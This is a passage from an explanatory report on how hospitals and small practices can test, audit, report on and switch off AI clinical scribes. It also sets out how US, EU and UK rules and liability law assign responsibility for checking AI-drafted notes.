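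| Stage | Who acts | What they measure | What stops the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | IT department | Every AI feature in use, with its version | A feature has no named owner |
| Risk tier | Clinical safety officer | The worst harm a likely error could do | A feature takes effect without a signature |
| Purchase | Procurement team and safety officer | The vendor's error rates and contract terms | The vendor won't give version numbers or notice of updates |
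| Local test | Audit team | Errors in 60 acted consultations | A serious error recurs, or one group of speakers fares much worse |
| Silent trial | Audit team | Errors in 300 drafts that the treating doctors never see | More than 15 drafts contain a serious error |
| Limited release | 20 doctors and the safety officer | Errors left in signed notes, and minutes per review | Signed notes are worse than the doctors' own |
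| Routine use | Audit team | Serious errors in 200 drafts a month | 16 or more drafts contain one |
| Vendor update | IT department and audit team | The 60 acted consultations again | A new kind of serious error appears |
| Incident | Any member of staff, then the safety officer | Harm and near misses | An error seriously harms a patient |
| Retirement | IT department and safety officer | Which version drafted which note | The hospital can't trace notes with a known fault |

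### Finding the AI that is already there

A list of AI tools based on purchase records will miss features added by software updates, such as a summarising feature in the electronic health record. In the AMA survey, 9% of physicians did not know which AI tools their practice offered. The IT department therefore has to ask every software supplier which AI features are switched on, and ask again after each update.

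*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, published in September 2025 by the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), covers AI built into other products as well as tools that a hospital buys separately. The Joint Commission accredits US hospitals, and CHAI brings together health systems, patient groups and technology companies. Their guidance has seven elements: governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training.

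Staff may also use apps that the hospital never approved. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells staff to check that their organisation has approved a scribe before they use it. A ban on unapproved apps works better if the hospital also offers an approved one, since a doctor who is behind on notes has a strong reason to ignore the ban.

Once a tool is on the list, the hospital has to decide how closely to monitor it. The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest basing this on how directly the tool affects decisions about patients and what could go wrong if it performed badly. They advise frequent checks on tools that inform or drive clinical decisions, and periodic checks on tools that help with administration or documentation.

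A scribe fits badly into the lighter group, even though it produces documentation, because a note with an invented aspirin allergy can change the treatment of someone having a heart attack. A single product may also have several functions. OLVG's scribe drafts a note and sometimes suggests orders, and a wrong order can reach the patient faster than an error in the note. It makes more sense to give each function its own tier than to label the whole product "documentation".

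### What to settle before signing the contract

If a hospital doesn't know which version of a scribe it is running, it can't tell whether last month's test still applies. Fox and colleagues didn't know which version they were running. Before signing a contract, a hospital should therefore insist on version numbers and advance notice of updates. In *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a July letter to health service leaders, NHS England expects contracts to give the buyer rights to monitor performance, audit compliance and manage changes, including when the vendor updates the AI model.

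The Joint Commission and CHAI advise buyers to ask how the vendor tested the tool, how it looked for bias, and whether it will validate the tool on a sample that resembles the buyer's patients. The contract should also specify who monitors the tool. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a paper on heart tests, recommends that the institution keep its own record of the deployed version even when the vendor supplies the technical documents. This advice also applies to AI scribes.

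NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells each organisation, before launch, to appoint a Clinical Safety Officer and complete the documents that a national standard, DCB0160, requires. These include a hazard log, a monitoring plan and a safety case, which sets out the argument and evidence that the product is safe enough to use. A separate standard, DCB0129, applies to the supplier, and the organisation should ask for the safety report that goes with it. These requirements apply whether or not the product legally counts as a medical device.

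A hazard log lists the ways a product could harm someone and what the organisation will do about each. One risk named in NHS England's guidance is that a scribe turns a patient's hypothetical statement into a confirmed diagnosis. Suppose a patient says, "My sister thinks it's angina," and the draft lists angina as a diagnosis. The log entry would include the cause (the scribe misattributed the sister's guess) and the possible harm (heart drugs the patient doesn't need). It might also include a safeguard, such as stopping the scribe from adding to the diagnosis list by itself, and a requirement that the audit team count such errors every month, because a rising count would mean the safeguard isn't working.

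NHS England runs a registry of companies that supply AI scribes. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England checks only that their entries are complete. It does not endorse any supplier. A hospital can use the registry to collect documents quickly, but it can't learn from a listing how many errors the scribe will make in its own clinics.

### Testing on local patients

A system can perform much worse in use than on its developer's test data. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a systematic review of 22 studies, reports that some models' ranking score, the measure used for the sepsis alert, fell from 0.95 to 0.70 after deployment. Scribes have no equivalent score, but NHS England warns that accents, regional dialects, speech disorders and speaking English as a second language can also affect a scribe's accuracy.

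The cheapest local test is to have staff act out consultations from scripts. The audit team knows every fact the note should contain, so it can find omissions as easily as false statements. The consultations can include local accents, an interpreter, a change of mind about a splint and the brand names that local pharmacies use. However, acted speech is clearer than speech in real consultations, because actors speak one at a time and seldom mumble.

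A silent trial comes closer to real work. The scribe listens to real consultations and stores its drafts, while the doctors write their notes as usual without seeing them. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (2026), by Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, describes how to assess generative AI this way. Reviewers can compare the AI's output with a reference, grade it against a written guide, and check whether important statements are present. For a scribe, the patients must agree to a recording that brings them no benefit, and the hospital must keep the recording until someone has reviewed the draft.

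Each silent consultation also produces a doctor's note, so the hospital can check both that note and the scribe's against the same recording. Clinicians' notes also contain many errors, and without this comparison a hospital might reject a scribe for an error rate that its doctors already exceed.

The more drafts a trial checks, the more precisely it can estimate the error rate. If 15 of 300 drafts contain a serious error, the observed rate is 5%, close to the 5.3% at UC Davis, but the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%. Estimates for smaller groups are less certain. If 30 of the 300 visits used an interpreter and none of those drafts had a serious error, the true rate for such visits could still be almost 10%. A hospital that serves many patients through interpreters should include more of these visits in the trial than their share of all visits.

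Poursoltan and colleagues caution that silent deployment cannot show whether a tool improves care once people start to act on it. Nobody relies on the draft during a silent trial, so the trial cannot show whether users would miss errors in it.

### Limited release

In a limited release, a small group of doctors uses the scribe with real patients. NHS England allows pilots of up to four months, and they must meet every safety requirement. These rules prevent a hospital from calling a tool a pilot and then using it for years.

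The hospital now has to measure how closely doctors check the drafts as well as how accurate the scribe is. The amount of editing isn't enough to show this. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that few edits can mean either that the drafts are accurate or that the doctors aren't reading them closely. To tell which, the audit team has to compare some unedited notes with the recordings. It should judge each disagreement on the evidence instead of assuming that the human was right. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of AI that extracted hospital quality measures from records, in which human error accounted for nearly half of the discrepancies between the AI and people doing the same job.

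A more direct test is to plant errors in practice notes and count how many the doctors find. *From model failure to system harm* recommends testing how staff respond to incorrect AI advice before wider use. The hospital should not use real records for this, because a planted error could hurt someone. Suppose each of the 20 doctors reviews five practice notes, each containing one serious error, and they find 40 of the 100 errors. If 5% of real drafts contain a serious error and doctors catch the same share of those, about 3% of signed notes will still contain one. The hospital can then compare this figure with the error rate in notes the doctors write themselves and decide whether to continue.

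The doctors will know they are taking a test, so 40% is probably an optimistic estimate. Volunteers may also care more about the scribe than the other 180 doctors will.

### Audits and drift

After the full launch, NHS England expects organisations to audit clinical documentation, review incident reports and check system performance. It wants them to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer, and suggests comparing the supplier's reported figures with those they observe themselves.

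The number of draft notes a hospital needs to audit depends on the size of the change it wants to detect. Suppose 5% of drafts normally contain a serious error and the rate doubles to 10%. If the hospital checks 50 drafts a month and sets an alarm at five drafts with serious errors, it would have a 57% chance of detecting the doubling in a given month. It would also get a false alarm in about 10% of normal months. With 200 drafts and an alarm at 16, it would have an 86% chance of detecting the doubling and get a false alarm in about 4% of normal months. An audit of ten notes a month would detect little besides drastic failures.

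The sample also has to be random. If doctors choose which notes to submit, they will tend to submit the ones in which they noticed something. Where a scribe deletes recordings after a week, as OLVG's does, the audit team has to draw its sample every week, because by the end of the month most of the recordings will be gone.

When a live audit finds more errors, the cause might be a new model, a new template, a noisier room or patients describing more complicated problems. Replaying the acted consultations after each vendor update helps separate these causes. The speech is the same each time, so a change in the notes must come from the software. LLM output varies from run to run, so the team should produce several notes from each recording before attributing a change to the update.

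An update can also change what the scribe does. In its July letter, NHS England expects that scribes will later draft discharge summaries and order medicines or tests, and it asks organisations to have a process for reviewing changes in function. If an update adds suggested prescriptions, the hospital should treat that feature as a new product, start again at the risk tier, and keep the feature switched off until it has passed the tests.

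Drift is harder to measure in the sepsis alert because a useful alert changes the outcome it predicts. If nurses respond to a high score by treating an infection early, some of those patients never develop sepsis, and their alerts look like false alarms. Poursoltan and colleagues explain that a model can therefore seem to get worse because it is working. To separate this effect from real drift, a hospital needs a comparison, such as wards that start using the alert at different times.

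### Reporting errors and switching the scribe off

An audit of 200 notes a month misses most of what happens. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to record AI errors in their existing patient safety systems. They also advise sending details without names, where appropriate, to an outside body such as a Patient Safety Organization, which collects confidential reports from many US providers. A hospital that sees Cetraben changed to cetirizine once may dismiss it, but an outside body with 12 such reports can see a pattern. In England, local reports go to a national service, Learn from Patient Safety Events, and concerns about medical devices also go to the regulator.

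Staff will probably report only a fraction of the errors they see, as the health workers in Nigeria did, so reports are better for finding new kinds of error than for estimating an error rate. Staff would probably report more if they could send a passage to the safety team by pressing a button beside the note, with no form to fill in.

Reports help only if they reach someone who can act on them. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* examined Reddit discussions and proposes that users may have the authority to correct a single output but not the defects that keep producing the same error. Only seven of the 64 threads kept for the study were mainly about AI documentation, so this is more a suggestion than a finding, but the problem is familiar. For example, a dermatologist can correct the same drug name in every note and still be unable to stop the software from getting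 it wrong in the next draft.

The hospital should decide in advance who can turn the scribe off and on what grounds. In *Evaluating Fiscal Credibility Through the Lens of Durability*, Atiku and Olakotan (2026) propose that separate groups judge a tool's finances and its safety. An unresolved safety objection would block renewal or expansion until the hospital fixed the problem, the clinical safety lead accepted it with safeguards, or the dispute went to a higher level. For a tool already in use, the safety lead would decide whether to suspend it. Good financial results alone would not override the objection.

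Atiku and Olakotan did not test this arrangement, but it addresses a conflict of interest, because managers who bought a scribe to save money have a reason to find it safe. The hospital should also be able to switch off parts of the scribe. If the errors are all in suggested orders, it should be able to disable those and keep the notes. Any doctor should be able to stop using the scribe for one consultation without asking anyone.

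The notes an AI scribe drafted remain in use after the hospital retires it. If the hospital learns a year later that one version often halved paracetamol doses, it will need to find every note that version drafted, which it can do only if each note has carried the version number from the start. The hospital must also decide who will store any remaining recordings. Doctors who have not written a note unaided for three years may need some practice before the scribe is retired.

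### What hospitals do in practice

Many hospitals do much less than this. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that 47.4% of hospitals do not assess AI for accuracy and 51.4% have no protocol for assessing bias. A hospital that tested a tool once before launch could presumably count as assessing it, so probably even fewer hospitals keep testing after launch.

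*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to continue overseeing the software after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight vanishes once the software goes live, which is more than the finding shows. It is good evidence that published studies neglect this stage but weaker evidence that the hospitals did, because researchers who write up a launch may not describe what the hospital did afterwards. Yesil also doesn't identify the review, which makes its methods hard to judge.

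*From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* offers a plausible account of how oversight can lapse without anyone deciding to end it. Responsibility for monitoring spreads across departments, nobody keeps a consistent record of versions, and users' comments don't reach the people who could change the system. The project team has a budget and a launch date, but after the launch its members move to the next project and IT keeps the scribe running like any other program.

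Outside programmes are meant to give hospitals a reason to continue their checks. CHAI (2025) announced that the joint guidance would lead to detailed playbooks and then a voluntary certification, and both appeared in 2026. More than 100 health care organisations contributed to the playbooks, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. Topics include managing outside suppliers and overseeing a tool throughout its life. Digital Health Insights' *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification* (2026) reported that the certification started in June.

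The Joint Commission's certification covers governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training. It does not certify products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. A certificate is therefore evidence that a hospital has a process for testing its AI scribe, but patients can't infer from it that the scribe performed well. Because the programme is voluntary, the hospitals that apply are likely to be those that already do the most checking.

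*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how staff at an English NHS trust used recurring problems from AI deployments, mainly of a system that detects fractures, to write a checklist for later projects. They have since used the checklist for chest and lung imaging AI, but they don't consider this independent validation of it.

### The cost of checking

Time spent checking an AI scribe's notes reduces the time the scribe saves. Atiku and Olakotan argue that clinicians also have a "verification budget", a limit to the mental effort they will put into checking an AI tool, and that they stop trusting the tool when its errors require more effort than that. Their evidence is 39 comments from five Reddit discussions, and people who post about a scribe are more likely to be unhappy with it. They did not measure where the limit lies or whether tired reviewers sign unsafe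 notes.

Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day and takes five minutes to write each note, or 100 minutes in total. With an AI scribe, the doctor only has to check each draft. If each check takes two minutes, the total is 40 minutes a day and the doctor saves an hour. If a careful check takes four minutes, the saving falls to 20 minutes, and at five minutes the scribe saves no time.

The hospital may then use the time saved to book more patients. Atiku and Olakotan quote a clinician whose new job came with AI tools and a demand to see at least 21 patients a day. If each extra visit takes 15 minutes and doctors still have to finish on time, they have less time for checking. The last column assumes 29 sentences per note, the average in Asgari and colleagues' study.

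| Extra patients a day | Time left to check each note | Time per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 minutes | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 3 minutes 11 seconds | 7 seconds |
| 4 | 1 minute 40 seconds | 3 seconds |
| 6 | 23 seconds | Under 1 second |

With four extra patients, the doctor has time to read the note once but not to think about what it leaves out. With six, the doctor has no time to read it. The hospital's AI policy would require a clinician to review every note in each row, but with six extra patients the appointment schedule would make that impossible.

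Extra bookings also make the scribe harder to switch off. If a doctor with 24 patients suddenly had to write every note, they would finish 80 minutes late. A safety officer who knows that 200 doctors would face this delay will hesitate to suspend the scribe over a doubtful update, which would leave the hospital much less able to use its authority to intervene.

Atiku and Olakotan recommend that contracts protect the time AI saves, so that it goes to recovery or better care and not automatically to more appointments. This rule is reasonable for the first months, when nobody knows how long a proper check takes, but it is harder to defend as a permanent one because patients on a waiting list also have a claim on the time. A hospital could measure review time during the limited release, reserve that many minutes per note in the schedule, and use only the remaining saved time for extra visits.

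The central audit takes far less time than the doctors' checks. If an auditor needs ten minutes to compare a draft with its recording, 200 drafts take about 33 hours a month. If 200 doctors each write 20 notes a day, one extra minute of review per note takes about 67 hours a day. It is therefore worth spending a lot of time on audits if they improve the drafts even slightly. If the audit team finds that the scribe confuses skin creams with allergy pills and the vendor fixes the fault, every doctor has one less error to look for.

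### Clinics that can't run such a programme

A practice with three doctors has no audit team, and one of the doctors may also be the safety officer and the receptionist's manager. Even if somebody volunteers to audit, the sample may be so small that the practice can learn very little from a month with no errors found. If it audits ten notes a month and 5% of drafts contain a serious error, it will find no serious errors in 60% of months. If the error rate doubles, it will still find none in 35% of months.

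If twenty practices use the same scribe and each contributes ten notes, their pooled sample is 200, as large as the hospital group's. *Responsible and innovative AI for mental health care* argues that health systems with few resources will probably need shared governance templates, regional validation centres and reusable monitoring tools. Pooling works best for finding faults in the software, which affect every practice. It can hide a fault that affects only one practice, such as trouble with the language most of its patients speak.

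England has part of this structure. A practice without the skills to complete the safety documents can ask for help from its integrated care board, the regional body that plans local NHS services. NHS England also plans to publish example hazard logs and safety cases during 2026 and 2027. In the United States, the Joint Commission and CHAI say that monitoring should suit the setting, and that a vendor or another outside party can provide some of it. This is practical, but a vendor has an interest in the result, so the practice should at least ask to see the errors the vendor found, not just a percentage.

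A small practice can still do some checks. One doctor can take charge of the AI scribe, know how to turn it off and receive every complaint about it. The practice can leave suggested orders and automatic coding switched off, since these functions do harm fastest. Each doctor can compare one note a week with its recording, which will show them what the scribe tends to get wrong, though it won't measure the error rate. Patients can read their own notes and will often notice if a note names the wrong knee or a drug they have never taken.

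A three-doctor practice cannot run a silent trial of 300 drafts, so it has to rely on one run elsewhere. Before buying a tool, it can ask whether a hospital or regional body has tested the same version on similar patients, and ask for the results. If nobody has, the practice would do better to wait.

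## Who is responsible for checking, and what do the rules require?

A small practice that cannot test its AI scribe is still responsible for the notes its doctors sign. In the BMJ article *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors.

Their example is a routine thyroid scan. An endocrinologist examines a nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the AI result, the patient may have a biopsy she doesn't need. A doctor who overrides it has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the nodule then turns out to be cancer, treatment starts late and the doctor may be liable for the delay.

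Following the AI and overriding it both carry risk, but overriding takes more work, and its worst outcome is easier to blame on the doctor. An unsure doctor therefore has a reason, unrelated to the nodule, to go along with the AI.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. This recommendation assumes that clinicians can reliably catch the errors of complex systems while also caring for patients, and the trials with planted errors give good reason to doubt that they can. In June, Abulibdeh and colleagues argued in The Lancet that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce review to cursory approval, according to HIFA's *The Lancet* (2026).

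### Why keep the clinician answerable?

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the boards that license and discipline US physicians. In *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), the FSMB argues for holding physicians responsible, partly on legal grounds. Medical boards have no power over AI tools, but they are the only regulators with explicit authority over the physicians who use them. The FSMB also reasons that physicians who choose to use AI accept responsibility for how they respond to its advice.

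The FSMB expects physicians who follow an AI's advice to be able to explain why, and those who depart from it to document their reasons. Following the advice without a reason may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. Even when an algorithm is too complex for anyone to trace, physicians should offer a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its output. The FSMB's report is not binding, but medical boards may draw on it when they decide whether to discipline a physician.

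The FSMB writes that a doctor's reason for disagreeing with an AI should generally be that following it would not uphold the standard of care. Read strictly, this makes the AI's opinion the default. That would make the endocrinologist's position harder, because a doctor who thinks a biopsy would be acceptable but unnecessary doesn't have that reason.

AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) offers a different argument, that physicians weigh the evidence against a patient's circumstances and goals, and that patients rely on them for an accountability that technology cannot provide alone. There is also a practical reason to hold the doctor answerable. The doctor, unlike the developer, can ask the 82-year-old man what he buys at the supermarket, and has more reason to ask when responsible for the decision.

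The FSMB's reasoning is weakest where it assumes that doctors choose to use AI. A doctor whose hospital switched on a summarising feature in the health record may have had no say in it. The FSMB partly allows for this by asking the organisations that select AI tools to train physicians, give them performance reports and review the tools regularly. In October 2026, provider groups urged the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*.

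Both sides could therefore agree that the doctor is responsible for the decision and the developer for the tool. It is harder to assign responsibility for an error that the doctor could in principle have caught but had no realistic chance of catching in a ten-minute appointment.

### The FDA's test

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 takes some clinical decision support out of the legal definition of a medical device. Software outside the definition can go on sale without FDA review. To qualify, it must meet four criteria:

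1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing or continuous glucose readings.
2. It works from medical information, such as a recorded diagnosis, a single laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement with recommendations and does not replace or direct that judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on it.

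The FDA explains how it interprets these criteria in its final but non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built the software, what data they used and how it performed in testing. The output should also show which facts about the patient matter to the recommendation and which are missing. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation.

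In one of the FDA's examples, a program reads a patient's record after her annual mammogram and lists options for follow-up. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and clearly identified its users and patients. The program still counts as a device, even though the decision isn't urgent, because the doctor can't see which information it used, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or which factors led to the recommendation.

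A tool passes the test if a clinician could check its recommendation, even if no one does. The FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need usability testing to show that their tools meet the fourth criterion. Under the law, a tool that passes also avoids the agency's own review, so the clinician's check takes its place, almost exactly as the BMJ critique describes.

LLMs fit the fourth criterion poorly. A description of how a developer trained an LLM does little to help a doctor understand why it recommended a particular drug, and the LLM's own explanation is not reliable either.

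### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued the revised guidance on 6 January and a corrected version on 29 January. Previously, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, software could stay outside device regulation only if it offered a list of options. The main change is that the FDA now does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program could recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

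The old rule was not clearly safer. A list reminds the doctor that alternatives exist, but radiologists who saw GPT-4's ranked lists agreed with its wrong diagnoses far more often than those who saw a single diagnosis. The new condition is harder to defend, because whether only one option is appropriate depends on the patient, and the developer has to design the software without knowing who the patient will be. An LLM that names one blood thinner might meet the condition for a healthy 60-year-old but not for an 82-year-old man who recently bled from an ulcer.

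The FDA also moved its limit on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the agency's approach to urgent decisions is unchanged and that it still hasn't defined which decisions are urgent. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a looser policy that lets more products reach the market without review. Both readings are reasonable, because the FDA has relaxed its policy for routine advice but not for emergencies.

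### Which tools count as devices

The guidance includes examples close to several of the tools discussed so far.

| Tool | FDA's position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI that assesses a thyroid nodule on ultrasound | Device | It analyses a medical image |
| Sepsis alert | Device | It raises an alarm about a life-threatening condition |
| Prioritised list of treatments for atrial fibrillation | Not a device, if the doctor can review the basis | It works from a recorded diagnosis |
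| Drug-interaction warning | Not a device, on the same condition | It matches the record with drug labels or reviewed sources |
| Treatment advice for patients | Device | The user is not a health professional |

The FDA has not necessarily examined every tool that counts as a medical device. The agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for some lower-risk software, and Toro-Tobon and colleagues describe risk scores in emergency departments as often locally developed and unregulated. They say the same of the general-purpose AI that doctors use in primary care. Whether a product legally counts as a device also depends on what its maker intends it to do, so a chatbot company has a reason to state that its health feature is not for diagnosis or treatment.

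An ambient scribe that only drafts notes is probably not a medical device, because it records a consultation without giving advice about it. The FDA lists patient summaries, such as discharge papers, among the functions that can fall outside the device definition. No federal regulator therefore tests the accuracy of a basic scribe's notes before a hospital buys the product. If a scribe also suggests diagnoses or orders, the FDA can treat that part of the product as a device and the rest as ordinary software.

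The FDA is considering a different approach to generative AI. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that changes no policy. Under this approach, the FDA would grade each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Tools for patients could be rated riskier because patients cannot check the output, and adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not make it count as less directive.

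The paper also asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Developers might have to repeat their original tests periodically, or have independent clinicians review samples of real outputs. These checks wouldn't depend on the treating doctor, but some faults would come to light only after patients had encountered them. The FDA has received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

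### Federal transparency rules and state laws

DiMe's *Defining the role of the physician in the digital and AI era* points out that the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine. Rules about how clinicians use AI therefore come from elsewhere.

HTI-1, a 2024 US federal regulation, requires developers of certified electronic health records to give users access to 31 facts about any predictive AI they supply, including its intended use, training data and test results. This disclosure rule, which took effect in January 2025, makes the AI easier to check but does not require anyone to check it. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing the rule. If it is removed, hospitals would have to obtain these facts through their contracts.

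Some states require a clinician to review AI output. Since September 2025, Texas Senate Bill 1188 has allowed practitioners to use AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations if they review all the records it creates, following standards from the state medical board. They must also tell patients they use it. An August 2025 Illinois law bars therapists from letting AI produce treatment plans unless a licensed professional reviews and approves them.

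Both laws require a person to act, not just to be named as the reviewer. But neither sets a minimum review time, requires employers to provide time for review, or requires anyone to measure whether reviewers find errors. A doctor who scrolls through a note in five seconds could claim to have reviewed it.

Since January 2025, California's Assembly Bill 3030 has required health providers to label clinical messages that generative AI has written to patients, and to explain how to reach a person. Providers can leave out the label if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. The law therefore encourages review but doesn't require it. A clinic in a hurry could approve drafts without checking them properly to avoid the label, and patients would then have neither the warning nor a real check.

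### The European Union

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect in February 2025, requires organisations that supply or use AI to take measures to give their staff enough AI literacy for the systems they work with. It covers ordinary AI scribes as well as riskier tools. The duty concerns training, so a hospital could satisfy it without anyone checking a particular note. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing it with a requirement that governments and the Commission encourage such training.

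Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* explains that the people overseeing a system should be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Under Article 26, organisations that use the system, such as hospitals, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor its performance and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk.

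These two articles come closest to requiring a check that works. A hospital that named a doctor as reviewer would still breach Article 26 if the doctor had no training on the system or no power to override it. It is less clear whether the article requires enough time for the review. It sets no minimum time per note, but a doctor with 23 seconds for each one could reasonably argue that the hospital had not provided the "necessary support".

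Neither article binds hospitals yet for AI in medical devices. Under the original Act, both would apply to these systems from 2 August 2027, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone this to 2 August 2028. They also agreed to postpone the date for the separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency patient triage, from August 2026 to December 2027.

Many documentation tools will remain outside Articles 14 and 26 even then. A system is high-risk if it is a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that examines products before sale, but writing clinical text does not by itself make it high-risk. A scribe that turns a conversation into a note will often not need a notified body's assessment, while one that also suggests diagnoses may. The Act's strongest oversight rules may therefore not apply to the product whose output doctors read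 most often.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates AI that counts as a medical device, and whether an AI scribe counts as one depends on its intended purpose. The agency set up a national commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

In England, the NHS safety standard DCB0160 is stricter than most of the US rules because it requires organisations to keep a hazard log even for an AI scribe that isn't classed as a medical device. If the log lists "doctor signs without reading" as a risk, the hospital must describe what it will do about it. The standard's value depends on what the hospital writes, which could be just "clinician must review". The General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, holds them responsible for the decisions they make when using AI, but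 this rule doesn't make it possible for them to check the AI's work properly.

### Liability: what the law already settles

Suppose an AI scribe adds an aspirin allergy to a patient's note and the doctor signs it. A month later the patient has a heart attack, and an emergency team withholds aspirin because of the note. The patient survives with a badly damaged heart and sues the doctor, the hospital and the scribe's developer.

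Ordinary negligence law applies to a doctor who misses an error in text written by AI. In the United States, the patient would have to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused the harm. Using AI does not change that test. The doctor can be liable even though the software made the error, but only if a reasonable doctor would have caught it.

A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of doctors it employs. Courts in many states also hold hospitals to duties of their own, such as providing safe equipment and competent staff. The patient could argue that the hospital was negligent if it bought an AI scribe without testing it or left doctors no time to read its notes. Courts have recognised such duties for decades, but how they apply to AI scribes is largely untested.

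Developers' liability under US law depends partly on how their product reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that full FDA premarket approval blocks many state-law claims about a device's safety. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed such claims over a device that the FDA cleared because it resembled an existing one, which is how most AI devices reach the market. An AI scribe that isn't legally a device has no FDA approval, so its developer can't use approval as a defense. But a patient suing for product liability may first have to persuade the court that software is a "product", and US courts have disagreed about that. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the company behind Character.AI, a companion chatbot. The judge did not decide that the company was liable, and the parties later settled.

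A new EU Product Liability Directive will make it clearer that software, including AI, counts as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that day to write it into national law. A patient must still show a defect, damage and a link between them, but a court can presume some of this when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The developer's liability to the patient is not reduced if someone else, such as a doctor who missed the error, contributed to the harm, though the developer may still seek a contribution from the doctor or hospital afterwards. This partly answers the BMJ critique, because a doctor's careless sign-off would no longer reduce what a developer owes the patient for a defective product.

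### Liability: what is still prediction

No leading court decision seems to have divided responsibility for an LLM's clinical error among a doctor, a hospital and a developer, so any account of how judges and juries will do this is a prediction.

Experiments with mock jurors support the fear in the thyroid example. Bernstein and colleagues reported in NEJM AI in 2025 that when a radiologist missed an abnormality, people were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had found it than if the AI had missed it too. If real juries react the same way, an overridden warning will be strong evidence against the doctor. Doctors could respond by ordering more biopsies, most of them unnecessary if the tool raises many false alarms. But the participants read short descriptions, whereas real jurors would hear experts and could learn how often the tool is wrong.

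Contracts may decide who ends up paying. A developer can require the hospital to have a clinician review every output, and then argue that the hospital broke the agreement by leaving a note unread. It can also cap the amount it will reimburse. A large hospital group may be able to refuse such terms, but a three-doctor practice probably can't.

In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Malpractice insurance is separate, so these exclusions don't show that doctors are losing cover. Malpractice insurers might add their own exclusions, charge less to hospitals that audit their AI scribes, or ask for proof that doctors review drafts. Asking for proof could do harm if doctors only have to tick a box.

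Better evidence of review than a signature may already exist. Electronic health records usually log when a doctor opens and signs a note. In the aspirin case, the patient's lawyer could use this log to show that the doctor signed after eight seconds. The doctor's lawyer could reply with that day's appointment list, which shows 26 patients and no time set aside for checking. The log suggests that the doctor was careless, but the list suggests that the hospital had made careful review impossible, which a court could not tell from the signature alone.

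## Should people keep checking once AI outperforms them?

Laws that require a doctor to approve AI output assume that this approval makes care safer. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that it will soon make care worse. Their August 2026 JAMA essay, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, concerns the thinking part of medicine, not surgery or other physical procedures.

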